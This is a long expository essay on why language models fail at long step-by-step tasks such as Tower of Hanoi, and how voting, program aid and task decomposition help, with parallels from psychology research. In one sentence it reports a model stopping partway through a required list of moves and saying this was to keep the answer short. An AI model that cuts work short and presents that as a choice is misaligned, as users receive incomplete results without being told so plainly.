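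A longer version of *The Illusion of Thinking* gives better evidence by reporting where the first error occurs. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves before its first error with ten disks, but fewer than 50 with twelve. If every move carried the same small risk of error, the first error would come at about the same point in both. The model also solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, nearly every time, yet it failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that it had seen few examples of River Crossing puzzles in training.

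They also put the solution rule in the instructions, so that the model only had to carry it out. Performance still collapsed at roughly the same puzzle size as without the rule, on both Hanoi and Checkers Jumping. This counts against the view that a solver with the right procedure needs no further ability.

### Objections and later tests

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, attributes the failures to the design of the experiment. Some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs cannot get across in a boat that holds three. Lawsen also argues that models lacked the space to write out full solutions to Tower of Hanoi. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each move takes about ten. A limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the solution with twelve disks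 but not thirteen. In one replication, a model stopped partway through its list of moves and wrote that this was to keep the answer short.

The objection about River Crossing is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues now concentrate on puzzles with fewer than six pairs. But they note that most models already failed with three pairs. The length limit explains less, since the collapse on Hanoi came well before twelve disks. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255.

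In his most useful experiment, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, instead of a list of moves. They succeeded with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. He ran only a few trials, but the result suggests that models could state a correct rule for towers far larger than any they could solve move by move, but couldn't execute it reliably.

Asking for shorter answers did not fix this. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve Hanoi a few moves at a time, with each request starting from the position the last one had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth without making progress. But on River Crossing, the same model reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four.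 It had most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of crossings work. The number of moves a puzzle takes is evidently a poor measure of how hard it is for a model.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation that does not involve any failure of reasoning. When a model produces the next token, its attention mechanism weighs all the text so far. They suggest that the weights are slightly wrong, that these small errors add up as the text gets longer, and that the model produces a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers: a noise rate r, and the number q of directions in which an error can plausibly go. For q = 2 it simplifies to

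accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)),

where c is the length of the task. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. The model does well for a while and then gets much worse, although the noise rate has stayed the same.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list, with three models and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results well but failed completely in one case. A formula that treated errors as independent did not fit. So p^s, the usual estimate for s steps, is only a rough guide when one model writes all the steps in one long answer. If Raju and Netrapalli are right, short separate calls should help, because errors have less text in which to build up.

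Newer models get further, though not on every puzzle. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, all of which now have successors, on nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. All six solved the first two levels of Tower of Hanoi, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth. GPT-5 Pro failed at that level but had the best overall record, with about 80% of its answers correct, and was the only model to solve satisfiability problems up to the sixth level.

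Utsho and colleagues argue that a model that really followed an algorithm would get worse gradually, so an abrupt fall points to shallow pattern matching. That inference doesn't work for Hanoi, where a small, constant error rate can produce an abrupt fall. Their scoring also treats an answer in the wrong format as a failure, so some of the failures may have little to do with reasoning. The uneven results across puzzles are more informative, because a model that came first on one kind of puzzle could fail early on another, which a single scale of ability does not predict.

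### One move per call

Meyerson and colleagues accepted that models make errors at a fairly steady rate and built a system to correct them. They call it MAKER. For each move in the twenty-disk puzzle, it does the following:

1. It sends the model the rule, the previous move and the current position, and asks for one move and the position that results.
2. It sends the same request several more times in separate calls, so that no answer can influence another.
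3. It discards any answer that is too long or in the wrong format.
4. It counts each remaining answer as a vote and keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other.
5. It accepts that answer and uses the new position in the request for the next move.

The model's input therefore never includes the history of the puzzle, so it is about as long at move one million as at move two. In Meyerson and colleagues' tests, the error rate per move stayed much the same as they added disks.

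Step 3 discards some correct answers, but long answers are much more likely to be wrong. Answers of up to about 700 tokens were wrong about one time in a thousand, and longer ones about one time in ten. In one long answer, the model overlooked that disk 1 was on top of disk 2. It then found three legal moves when, under the rule, there should have been exactly one, and it reasoned in circles until it reached the token limit. Meyerson and colleagues first tried repairing badly formatted answers, but found it better to discard them because their reasoning was often wrong too.

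### The arithmetic of voting

A simplified case shows why a small lead is enough. Suppose a step has one right answer, which the model gives with probability p, and one wrong answer, which it gives with probability 1 − p. Voting stops when either answer is k votes ahead.

Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer winning, and swap every vote. This gives a sequence of the same length in which the wrong answer wins. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, and the swapped version has k more wrong votes than right ones. The original is therefore (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely. Since this is true of every such pair, the odds that the right answer wins are (p/(1 − p))^k to 1, and its probability of winning is

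1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

A task of s steps succeeds only if the right answer wins every vote. If the steps are independent, the probability of that is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s).

Now let p be 0.99 and s be one million. With k = 1, the first answer always wins, and the chance of completing the task is less than 1 in 10^4,000. With k = 2, it is still less than 1 in 10^44. With k = 3, the wrong answer wins only about once in 970,000 steps, and the chance of completing the task is about 0.36. With k = 4, the wrong answer wins once in about 96 million steps, and the chance is 0.99. Each extra vote of lead makes a wrong decision 99 times rarer.

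This takes relatively few calls when the model is usually right. The average number of votes per step is about k/(2p − 1), which is 4.1 for k = 4. The whole task would take about 4.1 million calls, about four times as many as a model that never made a mistake would need.

The same arithmetic shows when a weaker model costs less overall. A model with p = 0.9 needs a lead of nine votes to have a 99% chance of completing a million steps, which takes about 11 calls per step. It is cheaper than the model with p = 0.99 if each of its calls costs less than about a third as much. A model with p = 0.6 needs a lead of 46 votes and an average of 230 calls per step, so its calls would have to be very cheap.

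### The million-move run

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated each model's error rate on a sample of moves. The reasoning model o3-mini made the fewest errors, but they chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without long reasoning, because it had the lowest projected cost of the proprietary models. They aimed for a 95% chance of success and calculated that a lead of three votes would be enough. By the formula, a three-vote lead is enough only if the error rate per move is below about 0.36%.

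The researchers limited each answer to 750 tokens. For the first vote on each move, they set the model's temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is, to 0, so that its best guess would be among the votes. They used 0.1 for the other votes. The system made every move correctly. The model settled most moves in the first three rounds of voting, and the number still undecided then shrank exponentially with each round.

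One move, number 10,241, took 18 rounds. The model receives each peg as a list of disks from bottom to top, and on this move it sometimes read one list from the wrong end. It mistook disk 14, at the bottom of a peg, for the top disk, so it moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. The wrong answers disagreed about the resulting position, with some putting disk 13 at one end of the list and some at the other. MAKER counts two answers as the same only if both the move and the position match, so the votes for this error were split. The right answer kept pulling ahead when Meyerson and colleagues drew more samples, but a mistake that the model always wrote down the same way would have been harder to outvote.

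### Why the steps have to be small

With one step per call, the total number of model calls grows only slightly faster than the number of steps, s. Each step needs its own round of voting, so the calls grow at least in proportion to s. A longer task also needs a larger winning lead in each round, because it offers more chances for a wrong answer to win. But at p = 0.99, increasing the lead by one vote allows a task 99 times as long with about the same chance of success. The required lead therefore grows with the logarithm of s, and the total number of calls with s ln s.

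The cost grows much faster if each call covers several steps. Suppose each call returns m moves and MAKER votes on the whole batch. A correct vote now requires m correct moves, which happens with probability p^m. Most of the other answers will contain errors in different places, so they rarely match one another and are mostly wasted. Meyerson and colleagues' formula for the expected cost is approximately

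c × s × k / (p^(m − 1) × (2p − 1)),

where c is the cost of generating one step. At p = 0.99 and the same k, batches of 100 moves cost about 2.7 times as much as single moves, and batches of 1,000 cost about 23,000 times as much. The growth is exponential in m, the number of steps given to each call.

This assumes that voting requires exact agreement on a whole batch and that p is the same for any batch size. It doesn't rule out having the model look several moves ahead but vote only on the next one.

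### When the vote goes wrong

MAKER succeeded partly because Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and defined what counts as a step. They have also tried a more general version, in which the model proposes ways to split a task and then votes on them. This version scored 100% on multiplying two five-digit numbers and 95% on six-digit numbers. The result is promising, but multiplication is another task with a standard method.

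Errors on the same step must also be largely independent, because asking again doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake every time. In two runs over the same 10,000 random moves, gpt-4.1-mini got no move wrong in both runs. But over the full million moves, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent, especially when the software repaired badly formatted answers instead of discarding them.

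The most important condition is that the right answer must be the most likely one. If there are only two possible answers, p must be above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, voting makes no difference, however large the lead. Below 0.5, voting makes the wrong answer more likely to win. A model with p = 0.4 is right 40% of the time on a single try, but only 23% of the time with a vote that requires a lead of three, and less than 2% with a lead of ten. If there are several wrong answers, p can be lower. A right answer with 40% of the votes will still tend to win if three wrong answers have 20% each.

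Hanoi meets this condition unusually well. *LEAD* tested it by applying the same kind of voting to Checkers Jumping, again with the strategy in the instructions. The models almost never erred on most steps, but were wrong more than half the time on a few. With eleven pieces on each side, o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of runs. With twelve, it solved only 16%, because on some steps a wrong answer had become the most common one, and requiring a larger lead in the vote would not have corrected that.

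The models usually picked the right move on these steps but wrote down the wrong position afterwards. Pieces of the same colour were written as identical letters, and in a long row of them o4-mini tended to leave one out, while GPT-5.2 tended to add one. Hanoi avoids this because every disk has its own number. *LEAD* suggests that numbering the checkers might remove many of the errors, though the study did not test this. If so, the difficulty comes less from the puzzle than from the notation each call uses to pass the position to the next.

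*LEAD* instead gave the model a little more context. If repeated answers to the same step disagree, the software asks for the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before it. It discards predictions that conflict with moves already made, then uses a vote to choose only the next move. On one step with fifteen pieces a side, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it started at that step and every time it started two steps earlier. With this method, o4-mini solved 56% of runs with twelve pieces and 76% with thirteen. At twelve pieces, the method used over four times as many tokens as ordinary voting.

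So the smallest possible step is not always the best one. The model's ability also still matters. Steps that the model usually gets wrong first appeared at twelve pieces for o4-mini and at fifteen for GPT-5.2. Voting lets a weaker model complete a long task, but the model must still be able to handle the hardest step. The hard steps differ from model to model, so a mixed group of models might get past some steps that would stop a single model.

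### Letting a program do the exact part

A simpler way to prevent miscounted checkers is to let a program update the board. The model would choose the move, and a few lines of code would carry it out without losing a piece. A program can solve the Tower of Hanoi by itself, and Meyerson and colleagues grant that nobody needs a language model for it.

In a program-aided language model, a design that Luyu Gao and colleagues introduced in 2023, the model reads a problem and writes a short program, which an ordinary computer runs to get the answer. The model still has to work out which calculation the problem requires, but it no longer has to do the arithmetic. Lawsen's test with 15 disks used the same idea.

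Shojaee and colleagues did not let the models in their experiments write programs for a computer to run. They compare doing so to a student using software in an exam on integration by hand, when the teacher already knows the answers and wants to test understanding. Their objection is reasonable if the aim is to measure what a model can do unaided, but irrelevant if the aim is to find out what it takes to solve a problem. A model with a computer is a better solver than the same model without one, even if its language ability has not improved. The remaining risk is that the model writes the wrong program, because the computer will run it as written.

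A program-aided model still decides what to compute. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (Gowda, 2026) moves some of those decisions to an ordinary program as well. Before the model sees the request, the program answers every part that has a definite answer. The model receives these answers as fixed facts and fills in the rest.

If x is the request and H is the program, the program's part of the answer is

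y = H(x).

No model appears in this equation, so weak and strong models must get the same result on that part. Gowda calls this "parity by construction". The whole answer still depends on the model for whatever the program leaves to it. Equal scores on the program's part are expected if the software works as intended, so the things to measure are how good the program's answers are and how much of the task it can take over.

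### Nine models and 88 edits

Gowda measured this in a program for editing three-dimensional scenes, where users describe changes in ordinary language. If a user asks to raise a lamp by two units, the software has to identify the object, select an operation such as "move", and extract the value. When a request contains several operations, the software must separate them. It also has to name unnamed objects from descriptions of their properties, a task called labelling.

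The 88 tests covered these five jobs. Gowda ran them on nine models, from a version of Qwen with about half a billion parameters to Claude Fable 5.1, and trained none of them for the task. In the first arrangement, each model handled the whole request, using a list of the available objects and operations. In the second, a program identified the objects, selected the operations and separated multiple requests wherever the wording was unambiguous. The model extracted the values, resolved ambiguous cases and did the labelling.

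The models' overall scores ranged from 27% to 89% in the first arrangement and from 85% to 90% in the second. The table compares the weakest model with the strongest.

| Job | Tests | Smallest Qwen, alone | Smallest Qwen, with program | Fable 5.1, alone | Fable 5.1, with program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying objects | 22 | 5% | 91% | 68% | 91% |
| Selecting operations | 22 | 9% | 86% | 100% | 86% |
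| Extracting values | 22 | 68% | 86% | 95% | 91% |
| Separating requests | 13 | 0% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Labelling | 9 | 67% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| All tests | 88 | 27% | 85% | 89% | 90% |

The smallest model went from 24 correct answers to 75 without any training. Much of its trouble had been with the form of its answers, since it produced no readable operation in 51 of the 88 tests when working alone. This never happened with the program's help. The model also took much less compute to run, because its average answer shrank from 1,385 tokens to 26.

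Better formatting alone probably does not explain the levelling. Gowda also forced four of the models to answer in a valid format without giving them the program's answers, and all four did slightly worse than in the first arrangement. But the four did not include the smallest model, which had the most formatting errors.

The strongest model, Fable 5.1, gained almost nothing, going from 78 correct answers to 79. The program identified five more objects correctly than Fable had, but it got three operations wrong that Fable had got right, and Fable also lost a point on extracting values. The six strongest models had all scored 95% or 100% at selecting operations on their own, but all six fell to 86%, the program's score, when the program selected for them.

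The program therefore levelled the scores partly by holding the better models back. If Gowda had let Fable select the operations and it had again got all 22 right, its total would have been about 93%, higher than any score in the study. It makes sense for the program to both identify objects and select operations for the smallest Qwen, but only to identify objects for Fable. A program that helped an older model a lot may limit a newer one, so someone has to check for this and remove the program when it happens.

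The evidence is also narrow. Gowda is the study's only author and built the editor it relies on. The measurements cover one domain, with 9 to 22 tests per job, and Gowda ran most of the tests on the Claude models only once. The paper describes the same design in other settings, such as transferring recorded human movements to animated figures, but doesn't measure whether it makes the models perform equally well there.

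The design also would not work everywhere. The program needs objects with fixed names, a complete list of them, and a limited set of operations that either succeed or fail cleanly. A file system or a database meets these requirements, but a photograph does not. In the scene editor, the program can look up an object only because a person has already named it. To replace that person, a model would have to label the objects itself, and the strength of the model still made a difference on that task. The smallest Qwen named six of the nine objects correctly, and the two strongest Claude models named all nine.

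## The ability needed to find the parts

The main objection to using decomposition as a substitute for ability is that the hard step is recognising a problem's parts, and solving them afterwards is fairly routine. On this view, a weak solver who succeeds with a ready-made division has relied on the ability of whoever made it. The objection starts from cases like the scene editor, where a person had named the objects before the smallest Qwen model saw them, and the million-move run, where Meyerson and colleagues supplied MAKER's strategy. Leibniz made a similar complaint about Descartes, but the modern objection adds the psychological claim that intelligence tests measure this kind of recognition.

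The tasks in these tests give the claim some support. The psychologist Raymond Cattell, who proposed the term "fluid" for the ability to reason about new material, described it as a general ability to "perceive relations between any fundaments, new and old". *Fluid Ability (Gf) and Complex Problem Solving (CPS)* quotes this description and cites John Carroll's later analysis of 450 data sets, which identified induction as one of the two best measures of fluid ability. In an induction test, people have to find the rules behind the material themselves. Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, for example, shows a three-by-three grid of patterns with the last one missing. According to *Graph Mapping*, a paper about a newer reasoning test, the share of people who solve each item falls from 90% on the easiest to 10% on the hardest, partly because of the number and type of rules. But an item with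 more rules also gives people more to remember, so these figures don't show that people fail because they can't find the rules.

### Puzzles split in advance

*Complexity and compositionality in fluid intelligence* (Duncan, Chylinski and colleagues, 2017) tested adults on puzzles in which finding the parts was almost the only difficulty. Each puzzle was a two-by-two grid with the bottom right cell empty. The other cells each held a core shape with three more shapes attached. To fill the empty cell, participants had to see how each attached shape changed along the top row, then make the same changes along the bottom row. For instance, if the shape to the left of the core stayed the same along the top, it also had to stay the same along the bottom.

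In an ordinary matrix test, people have to remember one part of the answer while they work on the next, and then choose from a list of similar options. Duncan and colleagues removed most of that burden by asking participants to draw the answer in a box where the core shape was already printed. Participants could work out one part, draw it and forget it. In one experiment they also had no time limit.

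The puzzles came in two versions. The combined version used a single grid, as usual. The separated version gave each of the three attached shapes its own small grid, though participants still drew the whole figure in one box. O'Brien, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) report in *Cognitive segmentation and fluid reasoning in childhood* that adults with low fluid intelligence did poorly on the combined version, but that their errors largely disappeared on the separated one. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit writes in a summary of the research that problems split in advance "become trivially easy". Scores correlated strongly with a traditional intelligence test, the Cattell Culture Fair, according to the unit's *Cognitive segmentation and fluid intelligence* (2017).

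Both sides can use this result. People who had failed the puzzles solved them once somebody else had divided them into parts, as a believer in decomposition would predict, even though they hadn't become any more intelligent. But the people who needed this help were the ones who scored low on an intelligence test, which suggests that dividing a problem is a large part of what the test measures. The two readings are compatible because a ready-made division can replace the ability to divide, but somebody with that ability has to supply it.

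The procedure lends the objection some support. The instructions and practice items for both versions taught participants to deal with one shape after another, yet many couldn't do this unless the puzzle was already divided on the page. Solving the separated puzzles first didn't improve anyone's performance on the combined ones either. Duncan and colleagues suggest that the instructions may have hidden such a benefit by already teaching everyone the same approach. Even so, the experiment gives reason to doubt that telling weak solvers to break problems down will make them stronger.

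O'Brien and colleagues repeated the experiment with 115 children aged 6 to 10 at four Irish primary schools. Each child did ten combined and ten separated puzzles without a time limit and earned a point for every correct shape, up to 30 per version. The children got 56% of the shapes right on the combined puzzles and 89% on the separated ones. The difference is probably larger for complete puzzles. If errors on the three shapes were independent, the children would have completely solved about 18% of the combined puzzles and 70% of the separated ones. Their most common mistake was to draw a shape that appeared in the grid but didn't belong in the answer. They made it 7.8 times on average in the combined version and 1.7 times in the separated one.

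Among children, unlike adults, those with low fluid reasoning gained no more from the separated version than the others did, and they still scored lower. Fluid reasoning explained 16% of the variation in scores on the combined puzzles and 14% on the separated ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that all children of this age, like low-scoring adults, may rarely divide the puzzles by themselves and so need the help. That would explain the equal gains, but not why ability still mattered after the puzzles were split. Presumably some children also had trouble solving the parts or following the instructions.

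Splitting may not be the only difference between the two versions, because O'Brien and colleagues can't rule out that the combined puzzles also demand more memory or speed. *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations* offers a rival theory, stated in its title. Participants had to find the same relations in both versions of Duncan's puzzles, so this theory can't easily explain the gain from the separated layout unless the difficulty comes from having several relations in view at once. In that case, splitting would help by reducing the number of relations in view, and the practical conclusion would be much the same.

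Other experiments by the Cambridge group suggest that a weaker solver is likely to do better when given a divided problem one part at a time than when given the whole plan at the start. Tschentscher, Mitchell and Duncan (2017), in *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network*, had people look for targets under several independent rules. Adding rules made people with lower fluid intelligence do worse, even though only one rule applied at a time. Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012), in *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, found that the load depends on the total complexity of the instructions. When the instructions are complex, people may fail to follow a rule that they can still recite.

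### The general and the tumour

Duncan's participants had everything they needed on the page, but solvers often need an idea from somewhere else and have to recognise that something already in memory applies. The standard experiments on this use a problem that the psychologist Karl Duncker devised. A doctor cannot operate on a patient's stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weaker rays would destroy neither. The solver has to find a way for the doctor to destroy the tumour with rays and spare the healthy tissue.

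Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, first had people read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all are mined, and only a large force will set off the mines. The general needs his whole army for the attack, so he splits it into small groups, sends each down a different road, and has them arrive together. A doctor treating a tumour with rays can do the same by aiming several weak rays at it from different directions, so that they add up only where they meet.

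In both the story and the problem, a large force would damage the surroundings, so the solution is to divide it and have the parts converge on the target. The two have no objects in common, and the match is imperfect. The story mentions many roads, but nothing in the problem suggests that there is more than one path to the tumour. The mines also threaten the army itself, whereas the rays threaten the tissue around the target. A person who thinks of the general therefore still has to work out how the story applies to the problem.

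Pedone (2001) gives typical results. About 10% of people who had read no story found the converging rays. After reading the fortress story, about 30% found them unprompted. When the experimenters then told participants to use the story, about another 50% succeeded, for a total of 80%. The story thus raised the success rate by about 70 percentage points, but only 20 of those came before the hint. The people who made up the other 50 points had the right idea in memory and could apply it to the tumour, but didn't think of it until the hint.

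Gick and Holyoak varied the set-up, and the hint mattered each time they tested it. In one experiment, participants memorised the fortress story and two unrelated ones. They could pick out the right story and use it when given a hint, but far fewer found the solution without one. In another, some participants read the story between two attempts at the radiation problem. Although they already knew what they were looking for, solutions were still much rarer without a hint than with one. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, replicated the advantage of the hint and compared the task to remembering to carry out an intention. For example, someone may know they have to post a letter but forget to do it when they pass a postbox.

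These experiments support the recognition objection better than Duncan's do in one respect, because the hint only identified which item in memory to use and gave participants no information about rays or tumours. A computer with a short list of stored ideas and a good verifier might not need the hint, since it could try every idea in turn. That becomes impractical when the list is long, and each trial takes work because the solver has to decide what would correspond to the army and what to the roads.

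Storing the idea in a better form seems to reduce the need for a hint. In Gick and Holyoak's 1983 experiments, people described what stories with the same kind of solution had in common. According to Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), Gick and Holyoak sorted these descriptions into three levels of quality by how much of the converging solution they contained. People with better descriptions were more likely to solve the radiation problem, both before and after the hint. This suggests that a general principle comes to mind more readily than a story about soldiers, which is encouraging for anyone building a library. But people wrote their own descriptions, and those who wrote good ones may simply have been more able. Assigning good and bad descriptions at random would separate these explanations.

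Catrambone and Holyoak also point out that participants in these and most similar experiments got the problem immediately after the stories, in the same setting. Outside a laboratory, a useful idea may be years old and come from another subject, so the rate of unprompted use is probably lower than 30%.

If intelligence tests measure recognition, more intelligent people should need the hint less. The evidence for this is thin. *Individual Differences in Spontaneous Analogical Problem-Solving* reports a positive correlation between unprompted solutions and scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of questions with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, when it costs five. The correlation is in the direction the objection predicts, but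 the test depends partly on whether people stop to question their first answer, which is as much a learnable habit as an ability.

### When the familiar parts are the wrong ones

Recognition can also fail because the solver sees parts too readily. In matchstick arithmetic, the solver has to correct a false equation in Roman numerals by moving one stick. The solution to III = III + III is to turn the upright stick of the plus sign on its side, giving III = III = III. To find it, the solver has to stop seeing the plus sign as a single unit and stop assuming that an equation contains a calculation.

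According to one psychological theory, people solve such puzzles by searching for a solution using the current parts. When they get stuck, they change the parts by breaking a familiar unit into pieces or dropping an assumption, then search again. In *The Roles of Internal Representation and Processing in Problem Solving Involving Insight*, Wareham (2017) turned this theory into a mathematical model and proved that no efficient method works for the model in general. The time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

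The result applies to every solver, so if the model is right, nobody can have an all-purpose talent for finding the right parts quickly. Wareham also proves that efficient methods exist when certain features of the problem and the solver stay small, so people who find the right parts quickly must be benefiting from such restrictions. The theory attributes differences between people largely to their experience, which determines the units they see and the rules of thumb they try first. If so, much of what looks like a talent for recognition may be knowledge gained through experience. That weakens the objection, though people still have to break up the old units when they have learned the wrong ones.

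### Changing the model that divides the task

Researchers can test the objection with AI systems by having one model divide a problem and another solve the parts. They can then replace each model in turn and see which replacement changes the results more. If finding the parts is the hard step, replacing the model that divides the problem should have the larger effect.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Select-Then-Decompose*, found the opposite. One model wrote a plan that listed the subtasks and their dependencies, and a second model carried it out. Liu and colleagues tested all nine pairings of Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters on MATH, a collection of competition problems. Accuracy rose with the size of either model, but much more steeply with the size of the one that carried out the plan. Enlarging that model alone helped almost as much as enlarging both.

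However, MATH is a poor test of the value of dividing a problem well. In another of Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini scored 48% on MATH with this kind of planning and 50% when it reasoned step by step in a single answer. If a plan adds nothing, it can hardly matter which model writes it. Planning helped more when the model had to write a story around the answers to five trivia questions, raising its score from 50% to 64%, but Liu and colleagues ran the nine pairings only on MATH.

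Ability also matters more in the model that carries out the plan than in the one that writes it. A strong model can fix or ignore a bad plan because it could have solved much of the problem without one, while a weak model may fail at the parts even when the plan is excellent. In many problems, nobody can write the whole plan in advance because the result of one part determines what the next should be, so the model carrying out the plan is also finding the parts.

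*StructRL* (Yin, Woo and colleagues, 2026) provides a second comparison, from robotics. The researchers used trial and error to train GR00T-N1.5, a model that turns camera images and a spoken-style command into robot arm movements, on 16 simulated kitchen tasks. After training with a reward only for completing a whole task, the model succeeded 40.2% of the time.

In StructRL, a language model divides each task into subtasks that software can check in the simulator, and the robot gets an extra reward for each subtask it completes in a valid order. For example, packing a lunch becomes opening the box, adding the chicken and the apple in either order, and closing the box. The robot gets no extra reward for closing the box first. When Yin and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to divide the tasks, the success rate reached 49.1%. With Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with only 9 billion parameters,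 it reached 45.7%.

The small model made useful divisions, which counts against a strong version of the objection. But Opus's divisions had added 8.9 points, and the small model's added 3.4 fewer, a loss of nearly 40% of the benefit. The table shows where it lost those points.

| Tasks | Reward only at the end | Divided by Qwen3.5-9B | Divided by Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three shortest | 60.3% | 59.3% | 63.0% |
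| Five of medium length | 52.3% | 60.6% | 59.0% |
| Eight longest | 25.1% | 31.2% | 37.6% |
| All sixteen | 40.2% | 45.7% | 49.1% |

On the longest tasks, the weaker model's divisions brought only about half the gain, but on medium-length tasks they were slightly better than Opus's. When Yin and colleagues evaluated the same trained robot more than once, its overall score varied by about a point and its scores within each group of tasks varied more, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

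Yin and colleagues also varied the number of subtasks, and the results show that dividing the tasks in this benchmark takes little skill. With an average of one rewarded subtask per task, the robot succeeded 45.9% of the time, about as often as with Qwen's complete divisions. For a task that involves moving a chicken and an egg to a bowl and putting the bowl in the fridge, the one rewarded subtask was getting the chicken into the bowl. Five subtasks per task gave the highest success rate, 50.4%.

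Beyond that, finer divisions did harm. With 52 subtasks per task, success fell to 37.6%, worse than with no division. Yin and colleagues found two causes. Some rewards came too early in a movement, before the robot had achieved anything. The total reward for subtasks also grew with their number. When they limited this total in a version with 14 subtasks, success rose from 44.1% to 47.7%. Knowing when to stop dividing is part of the skill, although here the researchers could find the right number by trying several.

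### Familiar divisions and new ones

Neither study tests whether a model can find a way of dividing a problem that nobody has used before. Recipes and household instructions list the steps of kitchen tasks in order, and published solutions to competition problems list the steps of the mathematics. Language models are trained on large amounts of such text, so a 9-billion-parameter model may well have learned from it how people usually load a dishwasher.

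Yin and colleagues also did part of the dividing themselves. Their instructions to the language model listed the permitted kinds of subtask, such as grasping an object, placing it somewhere, or opening and closing a door. Software then discarded any proposed subtask that it couldn't check in the simulator or time using human demonstrations. The model's work was therefore closer to choosing and arranging subtasks from a small set than to devising new kinds.

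The two studies show that a fairly weak model can often recall or adapt a familiar division, which is evidence against the view that every act of dividing takes great intelligence. They provide little evidence about problems for which the familiar divisions fail, which the objection is mainly about. To test the ability to divide such problems, researchers would have to choose tasks where the obvious split doesn't help, give the parts to a model too weak to repair a bad plan, and then change only the model that divides. The matchstick puzzles meet the first condition because their obvious split doesn't help. Duncan's puzzles come close to meeting the second, since people with low scores could solve the parts but not the whole.

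### Paying for a division once

Even if finding a new division takes great ability, somebody has to do it only once, and others can then reuse it. This is the hope behind library learning. Radiotherapists, for example, aim beams at a tumour from several directions without rediscovering the idea or knowing the story of the general. The recognition objection concerns how people find divisions, not how many others can use them afterwards, so it doesn't refute this reply.

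Whether this saves anything depends on three costs. Let D be the one-off cost of discovering the division, c the cost of solving each problem with it, and C the cost of solving each problem without it. For n problems, the total is D + nc with the division and nC without it. The division pays for itself when

D + nc < nC, or n > D/(C − c).

This requires c to be less than C. Otherwise the division never pays, however often anyone uses it.

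Suppose an able model can solve a certain kind of problem whole for $10, while a weaker model can solve it for $1 if it is given the division into parts. If discovering the division costs $500, reusing it becomes cheaper overall from the 56th problem onwards, because each problem saves $9. A thousand problems would cost $1,500 with the division and $10,000 without it.

Ability affects D, the cost of finding a division, most of all. If each attempt costs d and succeeds with probability q, and the solver can tell when it has succeeded, D averages d/q. The $500 might come from an able model whose attempts cost $10 each and succeed once in 50. A weak model's attempts might cost only $1 each but succeed once in 10,000, which raises D to $10,000 and moves the break-even point to the 1,112th problem. With these figures, it makes sense to use the able model to find the division and the weak one to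 apply it.

StructRL works roughly this way. Opus divided each of the 16 tasks into parts once, before training. The robot then made 51,200 attempts, or about 3,200 per task if they were evenly spread, and software checked its progress against the stored divisions without calling a language model again. Yin and colleagues have published the divisions, so other laboratories can repeat the training without paying for that step.

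The calculation assumes that the new problems share the structure of the old ones and that the solver knows it. Gick and Holyoak's results make the second assumption doubtful. Suppose that only a fraction f of new problems fit the division, and that checking whether a problem fits costs r. The average saving per problem falls from C − c to f(C − c) − r, and the break-even point becomes

n > D/(f(C − c) − r).

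With D at $500 again, if half the problems fit and each check costs $1, the net saving is $3.50 per problem, and the division pays for itself by the 143rd problem. If fewer than one problem in nine fits, the checks cost more than the division saves, so it never pays for itself. Overlooking problems that fit, as most readers of the fortress story did before the hint, has the same effect as a lower f.

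The robot's trial-and-error training helped little when the structure of the tasks changed. Yin and colleagues tested the robot on 16 longer kitchen tasks that they had left out of training, which called for the same general kinds of action but in combinations it hadn't practised. It succeeded 4.8% of the time, compared with 3.5% for the same model before the trial-and-error training. Its success rate on single actions rose from 17.0% to 20.5%, so some of what it learned carried over. But for the new combinations, someone would have to divide the tasks into parts again and train the robot further.

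When a problem comes up only once, n is 1 and D can't be spread over later uses, so dividing the problem is worthwhile only if D + c is less than C. A library can lower D by supplying parts that make the division easier to find. If none of its parts fit, the remaining way to lower D is to use a solver who is better at finding parts.

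## Whether many limited solvers can equal one able solver

When no stored way of dividing problems fits a new one and no better solver is available, another option is to use more solvers. A group gets through more work than one person, but people disagree about whether it can also solve problems that none of its members could solve alone, even if each member works only briefly and sees only a small part of the problem.

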